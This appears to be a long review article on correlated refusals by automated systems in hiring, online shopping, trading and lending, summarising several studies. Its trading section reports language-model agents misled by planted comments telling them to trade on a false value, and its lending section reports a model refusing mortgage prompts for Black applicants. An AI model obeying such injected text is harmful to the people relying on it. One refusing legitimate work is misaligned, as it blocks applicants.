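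They traced part of the correlation to preference training, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to produce answers that people or a grading system preferred. Developers had released versions of some models from just before and just after this stage.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Ten agents worth, before | Ten agents worth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
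| Tulu 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The two Tulu models are better evidence than the Princeton model, which was right only 54% of the time before preference training. That is close to guessing, and guesses don't correlate. Begin and colleagues say the rise occurs because preference training concentrates a model's answers on the one it has learned to favour, so repeated runs give the same answer more often.

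This finding and the one about hiring point to different causes, preference training in one case and supervised fine-tuning in the other, but they are compatible because the studies measured different things. Begin and colleagues measured how consistently a single model repeats itself, while Bone and colleagues measured a bias and its overlap across different models. For an applicant, greater consistency means less chance that a second firm using the same model will reach a different decision by luck. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, also matters. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy fell by about 2 points.

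Llama agents that answered separately, without any market, had a correlation of 0.59, compared with about 0.60 to 0.68 in various all-honest markets. Most of the agreement therefore had a common cause, rather than coming from a cascade through the market price, which agents in the markets could see. Some of it must come from the questions, which concern popular misconceptions and vary in difficulty. Agents on models from different developers had a correlation of 0.40, which probably includes this effect. Ten agents with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

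The effective number describes how much a group gains by averaging. It mispredicts systemic exclusion because one dissenting firm hardly changes the average but is enough to keep an applicant from being shut out. In the earlier example, ten firms each refuse 40% of applicants, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, so the effective number is 1.8. If the ten firms were equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, 19% of applicants would be refused by all ten (0.4^1.8). The beta-binomial calculation gives 11%.

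### Trading agents that read the same news

The variance formula also appears in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a paper on financial markets by Ross, So and colleagues (2026). They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. Since any sensible trader buys underpriced assets, they removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the price gap, then measured how closely the rest moved together across models.

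Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, and capability scores (with a control for a shared provider) explained about half of the variation between pairs. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. In the résumé ratings in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, accuracy also predicted agreement, and a shared company had no clear effect. If this holds generally, spreading decisions over several providers will protect people less as all the providers' models improve.

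The evidence for that is still weak. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. At most four pairs could have shared a provider. Weaker models may also just be more erratic, and random variation lowers measured correlations.

Ross and colleagues estimate that the variance of the group's remaining error could not fall below 0.010 however many models are averaged, compared with 0.021 for a single model. By the formula above, averaging an unlimited number of such models reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

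Whether this correlation did harm depended on the information the agents received. In a simulated market for one asset, the researchers gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. When the agents had an accurate signal of the asset's value, the price followed that value more closely as the agents' share of the market grew.

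The researchers then showed every agent eight comments each round claiming that the signal overstated the value by 25% to 30%. When all the traders were language models, the gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Agents that had always traded in the right direction after reading neutral comments now did so 42% to 68% of the time.

Something similar could happen with refusals. If many purchasing agents read the same false claim that a supplier is insolvent, they could all refuse to deal with that supplier. Using different models might not help, since the comments misled models from both Anthropic and Google. The comparison is limited, though, because the comments told agents outright to trade on the lower value, which makes them closer to planted instructions than to ordinary bad news. Prices also adjust in a way that many refusals don't.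 An unpopular asset gets cheaper until somebody wants it, whereas a job applicant with a low score usually has no chance to offer to work for less.

### Sellers that shopping agents pass over

Shopping agents come closer to deciding whom to deal with. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025, *Magentic Marketplace*) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers bought from agents for up to 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about their prices and services, received proposals and paid for one.

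All the models tested tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The models came from several developers, so this looks like a shared bias. A business with a slow system will be slow with every customer, and agents on different models could all pass it over. Each agent would have bought from someone else before the business's offer arrived, so none would have to reject it, and a record of refusals wouldn't show that the business had been excluded.

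Most models also contacted only a small fraction of the businesses that their searches returned, however long the list. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it was shown, but this did not improve its customers' results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting a larger number of unsuitable businesses makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

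Other biases differ between models, so a seller that one agent ignores has a better chance with the next. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave three models a page of eight similar products, with shuffled positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels. All three preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. These preferences can also change suddenly between versions of a model. An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row.

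The models agreed much more about labels and ratings. The table shows how the chance of a sale would change for a product that an agent initially chooses 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating raised by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

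The website awards the badge, so its decision affects sales through all three models. Shared data can thus link agents that have no model in common. The effect of ratings is harder to judge, because a better-rated product may really be better. Still, a seller whose rating drops by a tenth of a point risks losing sales through every agent at once.

Allouah and colleagues also found that the agents never bought some brands, such as Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers. An agent that buys one stapler out of eight passes over seven, so a product that is always second best will never sell, even if the agents find it acceptable. A bank that approves every applicant above a certain score doesn't have to turn away the second best. Sellers can also respond in ways that many rejected applicants can't. When another AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, its sales rose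 significantly in a quarter of the tests, by as much as 24 percentage points.

### Agents that negotiate without a clearing house

Peng and Garg find that sharing a model leaves the number of people hired unchanged, but their result assumes that the market reaches a stable matching. Agents that negotiate for themselves may not reach one.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested agents running on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash in small markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies. In some markets, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could apply, accept or reject at any time. In others, the job seekers' agents submitted ranked lists and a fixed procedure did the matching.

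The best known of these procedures is deferred acceptance. Each job seeker applies to their first choice, and each company provisionally keeps the best applicant it has so far and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, which may drop someone it was keeping to take them. The process stops when no rejected applicant has a company left to try. Because acceptances are provisional until then, an early one can't block a better match later.

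Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86% of the time in every setting. When the agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, they reached one at most 60% of the time in any setting. They did better when the job seekers' agents could choose whom to talk to, reaching 99% or 100% in a few settings, but most results were below 70%.

These markets had as many places as applicants, and the researchers fixed each agent's preferences in advance, so the experiment could not show whether employers' agents that share a model would leave the same people out. An unstable outcome doesn't necessarily leave jobs empty, since everyone may have a partner while two of them would rather be matched with each other. But the results weaken the assumption that agents will reliably reach the stable outcome on their own. If negotiations ended too early, some jobs could stay vacant, which is the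 exception Hedden and Raghavan allow.

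## Hiring records from employers that share one vendor

In the simulations above, researchers chose the applicants, the jobs and the models. Evidence about real applicants is harder to get, because vendors seldom share their records and one employer's files don't show where else a person applied. For years the best-known evidence was the story of one job seeker, Kyle Behm.

### Seven applications by Kyle Behm

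In 2012 Behm applied online for hourly jobs at Finish Line, Home Depot, Kroger, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreens and Yum Brands, and all seven companies turned him down. He had held similar jobs before, and doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. A Kroger employee told him he had scored "red" on the personality test, which suggested he might ignore customers when he was upset. The test asked applicants whether they agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful".

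His father, a lawyer, filed discrimination complaints against all seven companies with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The EEOC added two of them to an investigation of personality tests that was already under way, according to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?*

*Are workplace personality tests fair?*, a Wall Street Journal report by Lauren Weber and Elizabeth Dwoskin, identifies a shared test at only Kroger and PetSmart, two of the seven companies that rejected Behm. Unicru created the test, and Unicru's owner, Kronos, ran it. The other five companies may have used different tests with similar questions, since most such tests draw on the same psychological model from the 1930s. The case is often told as one of a single algorithm shutting someone out. Hedden and Raghavan, retelling it from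 a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil, write that all the firms used the same algorithm, but the original report does not establish this. Seven refusals in a row are also not rare for hourly jobs at large companies, as the comparison data below show.

### How pymetrics scored applicants

Bommasani and colleagues were the first to follow the same applicants across many employers that used one vendor's algorithms. The vendor, Pymetrics, gave them records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most employers were large, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

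Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, and 12 of them were the same for every position. The games measured traits such as planning, trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. In one game, according to Bana in the interview with Smith, players popped balloons.

For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from a random selection of profiles in pymetrics' own database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, where above 0.5 meant "recommend" and below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". A low score therefore meant that the applicant played the games less like the chosen employees than like people in general, which doesn't necessarily mean they would do the job poorly.

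On average, the classifiers did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not have read them all. That is probably right in most cases, but the records don't show what employers did next, and some clients sorted applicants into three or five bands instead of two. An earlier study found that, in smaller applicant pools, recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

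The vendor, pymetrics, reused each person's game results for 330 days. Two employers that shared a classifier would therefore give an applicant the same score, but different classifiers could score the same results differently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, describes the reuse as getting the same score twice, which is accurate only for the shared classifiers. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one employer, linking 142 pairs of employers, but very few people had applied to both employers in such a pair. Nearly all the correlation in the study therefore comes from different models that one vendor built in the same way and fed with the same game results.

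### People refused everywhere they applied

About 84% of the applicants made only one application, so their records can't show whether refusals were correlated. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. These are rates of systemic exclusion in the weaker sense.

The researchers calculated the baseline for independent refusals from the particular positions each person applied for, so a preference for selective employers can't explain the excess. They chart the result without printing the numbers, but a rough calculation gives the scale. The table uses two refusal rates, the overall average of 42% and a rate of 50%, which better fits the baseline in the researchers' simulation.

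| Applications | People | Refused everywhere | Expected if each position refuses 42% | Expected if each refuses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

At four applications, the observed rate is between 1.6 and 3.3 times the baseline. At ten, it is at least 40 times the baseline, although the observed 4% represents only about 21 people. The excess over the researchers' own baseline was far too large to be chance. In the beta-binomial model from the first section, a correlation of about 0.2 between any two decisions would produce the 10% observed at four applications. A single shared classifier would give a much higher correlation.

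The study counts positions, so some of the four applications may have gone to the same employer. If that employer used one classifier for several jobs, the refusals would match automatically and would not be evidence of links between companies. This was probably uncommon, because people made 1.24 applications on average, and a random sample of them had faced an average of 1.23 different models.

A harder problem is that people who get a job stop applying, so those with many applications are disproportionately people whom employers kept refusing. If firms decide independently, each refuses 42% of applicants, and one recommendation in five leads to a job that ends the search, then between 4% and 5% of people with four applications would have four refusals, instead of 3.1%. Discouragement has the opposite effect, because people who give up after two refusals never submit four applications.

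### The simulation with every model

The researchers avoided this problem in a simulation. A pymetrics classifier always gives the same score for the same game results, so the company could work out how each classifier would have scored people who never applied for that job. It ran 495 of its classifiers on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939 of the applicants.

No one in the sample was refused by all 495 of pymetrics' models, so no one was systemically excluded in the stronger sense. The person with the fewest recommendations got 52, or about 11%. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. If the person with 52 recommendations had applied for ten positions with models drawn at random from the full set, the chance of ten refusals would have been about one in three. With 25 positions, the chance of being refused for all of them would have been about 6%.

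Bommasani and colleagues then tried something more realistic. For each person they listed the models that the person had actually faced, and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models to 145, on the theory that people who apply for one job in common might consider each other's other choices. They drew models at random from each person's list and asked how many applications it would take before fewer than 0.1% of people were refused by all of them. The answer was 25, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. (Since 0.1% of 939 is about one person, the exact number shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

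Even a recommendation was worth fairly little, because the average position had about 1,400 recommended applicants and may have had only a few vacancies. The 0.5 cut-off did not limit how many people could be recommended, so less correlated models would have left fewer people without any recommendation. More of them might still not have found work, because the number of vacancies probably limited hiring. The study has no data on who was hired.

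### How much could differences in ability explain?

To check that the baseline was a fair standard, the researchers applied it to an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 very large US companies and recorded which led to callbacks. Refusals were close to what independent decisions would produce. Of the invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no callback, compared with an expected 33.3%. Of those with 16, 1.5% got none, compared with an expected 1.2%.

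(At seven applications, the number Behm made, independent decisions alone would leave 14.6% of these applicants without a callback. His seven refusals are weak evidence of a shared algorithm.)

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the contrast that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to having one vendor assess everybody. Bana likewise says in the interview with Smith that "something different" is going on in the data from algorithms.

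But the two datasets also differ in their applicants. Kline and colleagues were testing for discrimination, so they designed the résumés to be equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age. Real applicants differ in ability, which, as the first section showed, can push refusals above the baseline even when employers decide independently. The experiment removed this source of agreement, so it can't show how much differences in ability normally contribute.

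The way the re-analysis matched résumés also made employers' decisions look more independent. Kline and colleagues generally did not send exactly the same résumé to several employers, so the re-analysis counted two résumés as one applicant if they matched on name, race, sex, age group and a few other items, such as club memberships. Work history did not have to match, so employers who cared mainly about it may in effect have been judging different people.

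The share of the excess that ability could explain depends on how well employers can detect ability. Suppose half of applicants are strong and half are weak, and firms judge them independently, each refusing 42% of applicants overall.

| Strong applicants refused by each firm | Weak applicants refused by each firm | Refused by all four firms | Refused by all ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 42% | 3.1% | 0.02% |
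| 32% | 52% | 4.2% | 0.07% |
| 22% | 62% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| 17% | 67% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 12% | 72% | 13.4% | 1.9% |

The fourth row reproduces the 10% that pymetrics' applicants experienced at four applications, without any shared vendor. This requires each firm to judge applicants correctly three times in four, or two times in three if firms refuse half of all applicants instead of 42%. Differences in ability could therefore explain the whole excess at four applications if screening is reasonably accurate.

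It doesn't explain the 4% at ten applications as easily, because the same row gives 0.9%. A small group of very weak applicants could explain the difference, and so could the tendency of unsuccessful people to keep applying. Only about 21 people are behind the 4% figure, so there isn't much to explain.

It is unknown whether pymetrics' models were that accurate, because the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked people who suited the job. One reason to doubt it is that the models learned to recognise people who play like current staff, and according to the Journal's report on personality tests, academic studies have found at most a small link between individual traits and performance. Pymetrics' founders argued that observing behaviour works better than asking people about themselves. Another reason is that "ability" would have to mean much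 the same thing in each job a person applied for, and a cautious player might suit an auditing job but not a sales job.

If the models were not accurate, the agreement must come from something else they shared. Every client's model compared employees with people from the same database, so someone who played the games unlike most employed people could have scored badly with many clients. Or a player may have had a bad day, and other employers then used the same results. One could estimate the effect of a bad day from people who played again after their results expired. If they were refused about as often as people with unexpired results, the games were measuring something stable. If they were refused less often, much of the correlation came from a single session.

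Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the lack of information on applicant quality affects their finding about repeated refusals, and that they can't say whether the people refused everywhere would have done the jobs well. Bana tells Smith that "there is no causal evidence in our paper". Their argument still relies too heavily on the comparison with Kline and colleagues' data, which shows that employers decide independently about equally good applicants but not that employers with different vendors would do so about real ones.

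A better comparison would have several vendors assess the same real applicants. Even with several vendors, more applicants would probably be rejected everywhere than if employers decided independently. In the simulation with 20 language models described earlier, firms with varied models still left far more people without an interview than independent firms would have. The benefit of varied vendors to applicants is the difference in outcomes between using one vendor and using several, which nobody has measured on hiring records.

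The pymetrics records show that refusals were correlated across positions. They are not enough to determine how much of that correlation a different mix of vendors would remove. They contain no sign of a cascade, because each model scored the games without using other employers' decisions.

### Racial disparities that pooled audits missed

The study's other main finding doesn't depend on the baseline of independence. US guidelines flag a selection process when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier found no gaps that large, and Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest rate was 90% of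 the highest.

But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and the results look different when analyzed that way. The table covers positions with enough applicants who reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions that fail the four-fifths test | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% | 0.8% |
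| Share of the group who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 1.1% |

If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced. The true total may be higher, since more than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. For example, a tool might recommend 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 35% and 55% for finance jobs. If equal numbers of each group apply for each kind of job, the pooled rate is 52.5% for both groups, which hides the gap in finance jobs.

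Bana says this is roughly the pattern they found, but the published figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. Only 4 of 877 positions failed the test for white applicants, compared with 82 of 772 for Black applicants. The large gaps at some positions were mostly averaged with smaller gaps in the same direction, so the pooled gap was too small to fail the test.

Applicants were never asked for a name or photograph in the games, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, a person living near the poverty line may have good reason to take fewer risks in a balloon game than someone who has always had money. The models also learned from the play of employees who may have been mostly white, though the researchers could not check this. Lichtenberg reports that Harver,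 which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

Failing the four-fifths test is grounds for an investigation, but it does not by itself make a selection process illegal, because an employer can defend a process that serves a business need. About nine in ten positions passed the test, so Black applicants did not face the same barrier everywhere. The result matters for detecting correlated refusals because a vendor's average over all its clients can look acceptable even when more than a quarter of one group's applications go to jobs where the model puts that group at a clear disadvantage.

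### Screening tools that run on language models

Pymetrics' models were purpose-built classifiers that took game results as input, and the records end in 2022, before language models became common in hiring. Each client had a classifier trained on its own employees, whereas clients of a newer vendor may all use one general model with different instructions, which should make refusals more alike. But a language model can produce different outputs for the same input, which a classifier never does, and this should make refusals less alike.

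The campaign group Privacy International tested the second point in January and February 2026 on two screening tools, Manatal and Talenteria (*Humanless Resources?*). Two staff members wrote CVs, one for a legal job and one for a technology job. They used the vendors' free trials to submit each CV to ten identical listings (*Technical Annex*, 2026).

Both tools gave different scores to the same CV when it was submitted more than once. Talenteria scored the legal CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technology CV between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent with the technology CV, giving it a 28% match eight times out of ten. But when ChatGPT wrote a CV for the same person, Manatal scored it 55% on some submissions and 78% on others. Talenteria's video interviewer also gave the legal candidate scores from 4.9 to 6.0 for the same scripted answers.

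The researchers later set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two copies of the legal CV fell below that line while others cleared it, so the same person could have got either an interview or a rejection. (The trial software didn't apply the rule reliably. It rejected two copies of the technology CV that scored 2.83 and left others with the same score alone.)

This randomness makes a shared tool less dangerous for applicants near the cut-off by spreading refusals among them, but it does not help those the model rates lowest. If the legal CV falls below 6 one time in five, the chance that five employers with the same tool and cut-off would all reject it is about 3 in 10,000. The technology CV's best score was far below 6, so all five would reject it every time.

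Talenteria (2026) replied that the tests had used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation. It said it had since moved to the GPT-5 family, changed how it scores applicants and let recruiters override the score. It added that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. Manatal did not reply. The results show that such variation happens, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because they come from two people's CVs and from software that at least one vendor has since replaced.

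The tools more consistently favoured the CVs that ChatGPT had written, even though these contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". The researchers had given ChatGPT the full job listing, and according to Talenteria, a CV tailored to an advertisement's wording contains more matching terms. Applicants who describe their work in their own words could then lose points at every employer that uses either tool. Unlike Behm or pymetrics' applicants, they could fix the problem by rewriting their CVs, but only if somebody told them about it.

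## Lending records and shared credit files

Lenders were sharing information about applicants long before vendors of hiring tools did. Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* that tens of thousands of US firms report to credit bureaus every month. The bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion hold files on about nine in ten adults, and lenders rely mainly on these files for millions of decisions.

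Lenders also share tools for evaluating credit files. Companies such as FICO and VantageScore turn a file into a score that predicts default, and competing lenders can buy the same score. Many US mortgage lenders also run applications through Desktop Underwriter or Loan Product Advisor, the automated underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Unrelated lenders can therefore get the same result for the same applicant.

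Lending is usually closer to a threshold decision than hiring is. A lender that sells its mortgages gets its money back and can lend again, so approving one borrower needn't mean refusing another.

### When refused borrowers try the next bank

*Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that each use an imperfect test of whether an applicant will repay. The tests are independent, so someone who fails one may pass the next. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average borrower becomes less creditworthy.

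Suppose 1,000 people want a loan, of whom 800 would repay it and 200 would default. Four banks each use a test that is right 80% of the time, and anyone a bank refuses applies to the next.

| Application | Applicants who would repay | Applicants who would default | Good loans made | Bad loans made | Bad share of loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 200 | 640 | 40 | 6% |
| Second | 160 | 160 | 128 | 32 | 20% |
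| Third | 32 | 128 | 26 | 26 | 50% |
| Fourth | 6 | 102 | 5 | 20 | 80% |

The tests are equally accurate in every round, but the applicants get worse because those who would default are more likely to fail and apply again. A bank can't tell a first application from a fourth, so it treats them alike. Over the four rounds, 13% of loans go bad, compared with 6% if there were only one bank. Economists call this a winner's curse because the bank that wins a borrower may be the one that misjudged them.

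The curse also affects prices. Broecker shows that when all banks charge the same interest rate, each has a reason to undercut the others. A bank with a slightly lower rate attracts the applicants who passed several banks' tests and leaves its rivals with people who failed its own test.

If all four banks use the same test, a borrower who fails at one will fail at the others. The pool therefore no longer gets worse, but good borrowers who fail have no second chance.

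| | Four independent tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans made | 799 | 640 |
| Bad loans made | 118 | 40 |
| Would repay, but every bank refuses | 1 | 160 |
| Would default, and every bank refuses | 82 | 160 |

Sharing the test prevents 78 bad loans but also 159 good ones. The banks gain overall if a default costs them more than about two good loans earn, which is often true. The 159 people who would have repaid get nothing from that gain. This happens without an information cascade, since no bank knows whom the others refused.

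Banks may prefer a shared test to independent ones even if it is much less accurate. Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, calculates that 20 banks with a shared test that is right 53% of the time would lose the same fraction of their lending as 20 banks with independent tests that are right 90% of the time. But with the shared test, about 47% of the people who would repay could not borrow from any bank, while practically all of them could with independent tests.

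Shaffer adds that banks can set different cut-offs on a shared score. An applicant refused by one bank may then get a loan from a more lenient one, probably at a higher interest rate. But anyone who fails at the most lenient bank also fails at all the others, so that bank's cut-off alone determines how many people are refused everywhere.

US bank records fit parts of this theory. Among nearly 3,000 banks in 1990, those with more local rivals wrote off a larger share of their commercial loans, but the difference for consumer loans was not significant. Shaffer suggests this may be because consumer lenders share credit bureau data, but local rivals may also matter less for products such as credit cards, which have a national market. New banks attract people whom existing banks have refused, and they wrote off loans at about twice the usual rate in their third to sixth years. Shaffer thinks inexperience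 is an unlikely explanation because regulators require new banks to have experienced staff, but the data can't rule it out.

A representative of an early credit bureau, quoted by Gibbs and colleagues, warned that a lender that didn't subscribe would become "a dumping ground for undesirables".

### Borrowers who keep applying

In *Searching for Approval*, Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues (2024) studied repeated applications in US mortgage records from 2001 to 2013, covering about 1.3 million loans and 3.26 million applications. They used credit reports to count how often lenders had checked each person's file in the 45 days before the final application. Credit bureaus don't show these recent checks to other lenders, so a lender could not see that an applicant had already applied elsewhere.

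Borrowers with five credit checks were about 49% more likely to default in a given year than otherwise similar borrowers with one. Applicants with more checks were also less likely to be approved. Since the next lender doesn't know about the earlier refusals, this suggests that the refusals have a common cause, rather than one leading to another.

Some people are only comparing offers, so a credit check does not always mean a refusal. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked separately at borrowers whom lenders approved 98.5% of the time. In this group, those who searched more paid lower interest rates, as expected from shopping around. In the full sample, average rates fell up to the third check and then rose, which suggests that many people with more checks were searching because lenders kept refusing them.

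The researchers also fitted a model with two types of borrower. About 27% are almost certain to repay, and lenders nearly always approve them. The other 73% have a 19% chance of approval at each lender, so they need about five applications on average. By these estimates, 66% of the riskier group would have a loan after trying five lenders, compared with 19% if all five shared one test. The exact figures are doubtful because they imply that lenders approve about one application in four, whereas lenders in the data approved 87%.

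Frequent refusals also raise the price for people who do get a loan. Suppose each search costs a borrower $c$ in time and trouble, and a lender approves the borrower with probability $p$. A better offer is useful only if the lender then approves the loan, so the borrower behaves as if each search cost

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

Someone with a 50% chance of approval will settle for the same rate as someone who is sure of approval but finds searching twice as costly. Lenders can therefore charge more to borrowers who are likely to be refused. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if half the lenders in a region refused one group twice as often as the other lenders did, average mortgage rates would rise by 0.29 percentage points. The group would pay more even at lenders that did not discriminate.

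People refused by one lender can also get a loan from another when both lenders use algorithms. Carmichael (2017), in *The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market*, compared Lending Club and Prosper, two online lenders that set their terms by algorithm. The lenders did not publish names, so Carmichael matched people by date of application, small home town and length of employment. This identified 192 people who got a loan from Prosper on the same day that Lending Club refused them.

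Borrowers whom Lending Club had refused were twice as likely to default as others who got the same contract from Prosper. Lending Club's refusal was therefore informative, but Prosper's different algorithm still gave these people a loan. Carmichael suggests that such differences can come from the training data, the choice of credit bureau or the way a lender turns a credit report into variables, so two lenders can disagree even when they start from similar files.

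None of these studies counts the people whom every lender refused. Agarwal and colleagues assume that everybody eventually borrows, so they dropped applicants with more than 11 checks, who may be the ones lenders refused most often. Carmichael's matches include only people whom Prosper accepted. Counting people whose credit files show several checks and no new loan afterwards could give a rough estimate, but it would include people who changed their minds and miss anyone who expected a refusal and never applied.

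### Errors that every lender inherits

Errors in a shared score can affect an applicant at every lender that relies on it. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used credit files on 50 million Americans to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, predicted default. Rejected mortgage applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether they kept up with other debts, such as car loans.

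The score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Accuracy here means the chance that the score ranks a person who later defaults as riskier than one who doesn't. Blattner and Nelson tried to close the gap by training separate models for each group, giving disadvantaged groups more weight, and using machine learning on hundreds of details from the files, but none of this helped much.

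About half of the gap came from the files themselves. Some were thin, covering few loans or few years, while others contained past defaults or only one kind of credit. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) explains that one late payment from years ago can do outsized damage to a thin file, even though it may be a weak predictor of future repayment.

If every lender's model uses the same thin credit file, switching to a different model gives less protection than it seems to. Other sources, such as rent or income records, could give lenders more independent evidence, but only if they help predict default. When Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans, it did not explain the remaining gap.

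Less accurate scores lead lenders to refuse some people who would repay and approve some who can't. On balance, the inaccuracy lowers approvals for disadvantaged groups. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally accurate would close up to half of the gap in mortgage approval rates. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been refused even though lending to them made economic sense.

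A thin file gives lenders a shared reason to refuse, and it can also make one refusal lead to another. Someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so the file stays thin and the next lender has the same reason to refuse. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis" and propose it as a consequence of their findings, but they did not measure how often it happens.

### Language models and automated lenders

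Lenders that use the same credit data may also judge it the same way if they adopt the same language model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each application, varying only the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790), and asked the model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

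The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and proposed interest rates 0.35 points higher. The approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. Real lenders are more likely to give a model applicants' names than their race. When the researchers replaced race with names that people associate with Black or white Americans, the gaps fell to 1.3 points for approvals and 0.10 points for interest rates.

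Bowen and colleagues gave the same task to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight proposed higher interest rates for Black applicants, so a borrower could not have avoided the penalty by going to a lender that used a different one of these models. Approvals varied much more, from 58% to 100% depending on the model. No applicant would have been rejected by all eight, but only because one small model approved everyone, which would make it useless to a lender.

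One of the models, Claude 3 Opus, answered almost every prompt about a white applicant but often refused to answer when the applicant was Black. When allowed to explain, it often objected to including race in a lending decision. In an automated system, refusing the task for this reason could delay or block a Black applicant's loan.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the gap in rates shrank by about 60%. Two lenders using the same model could therefore treat the same applicant differently if only one of them added that instruction.

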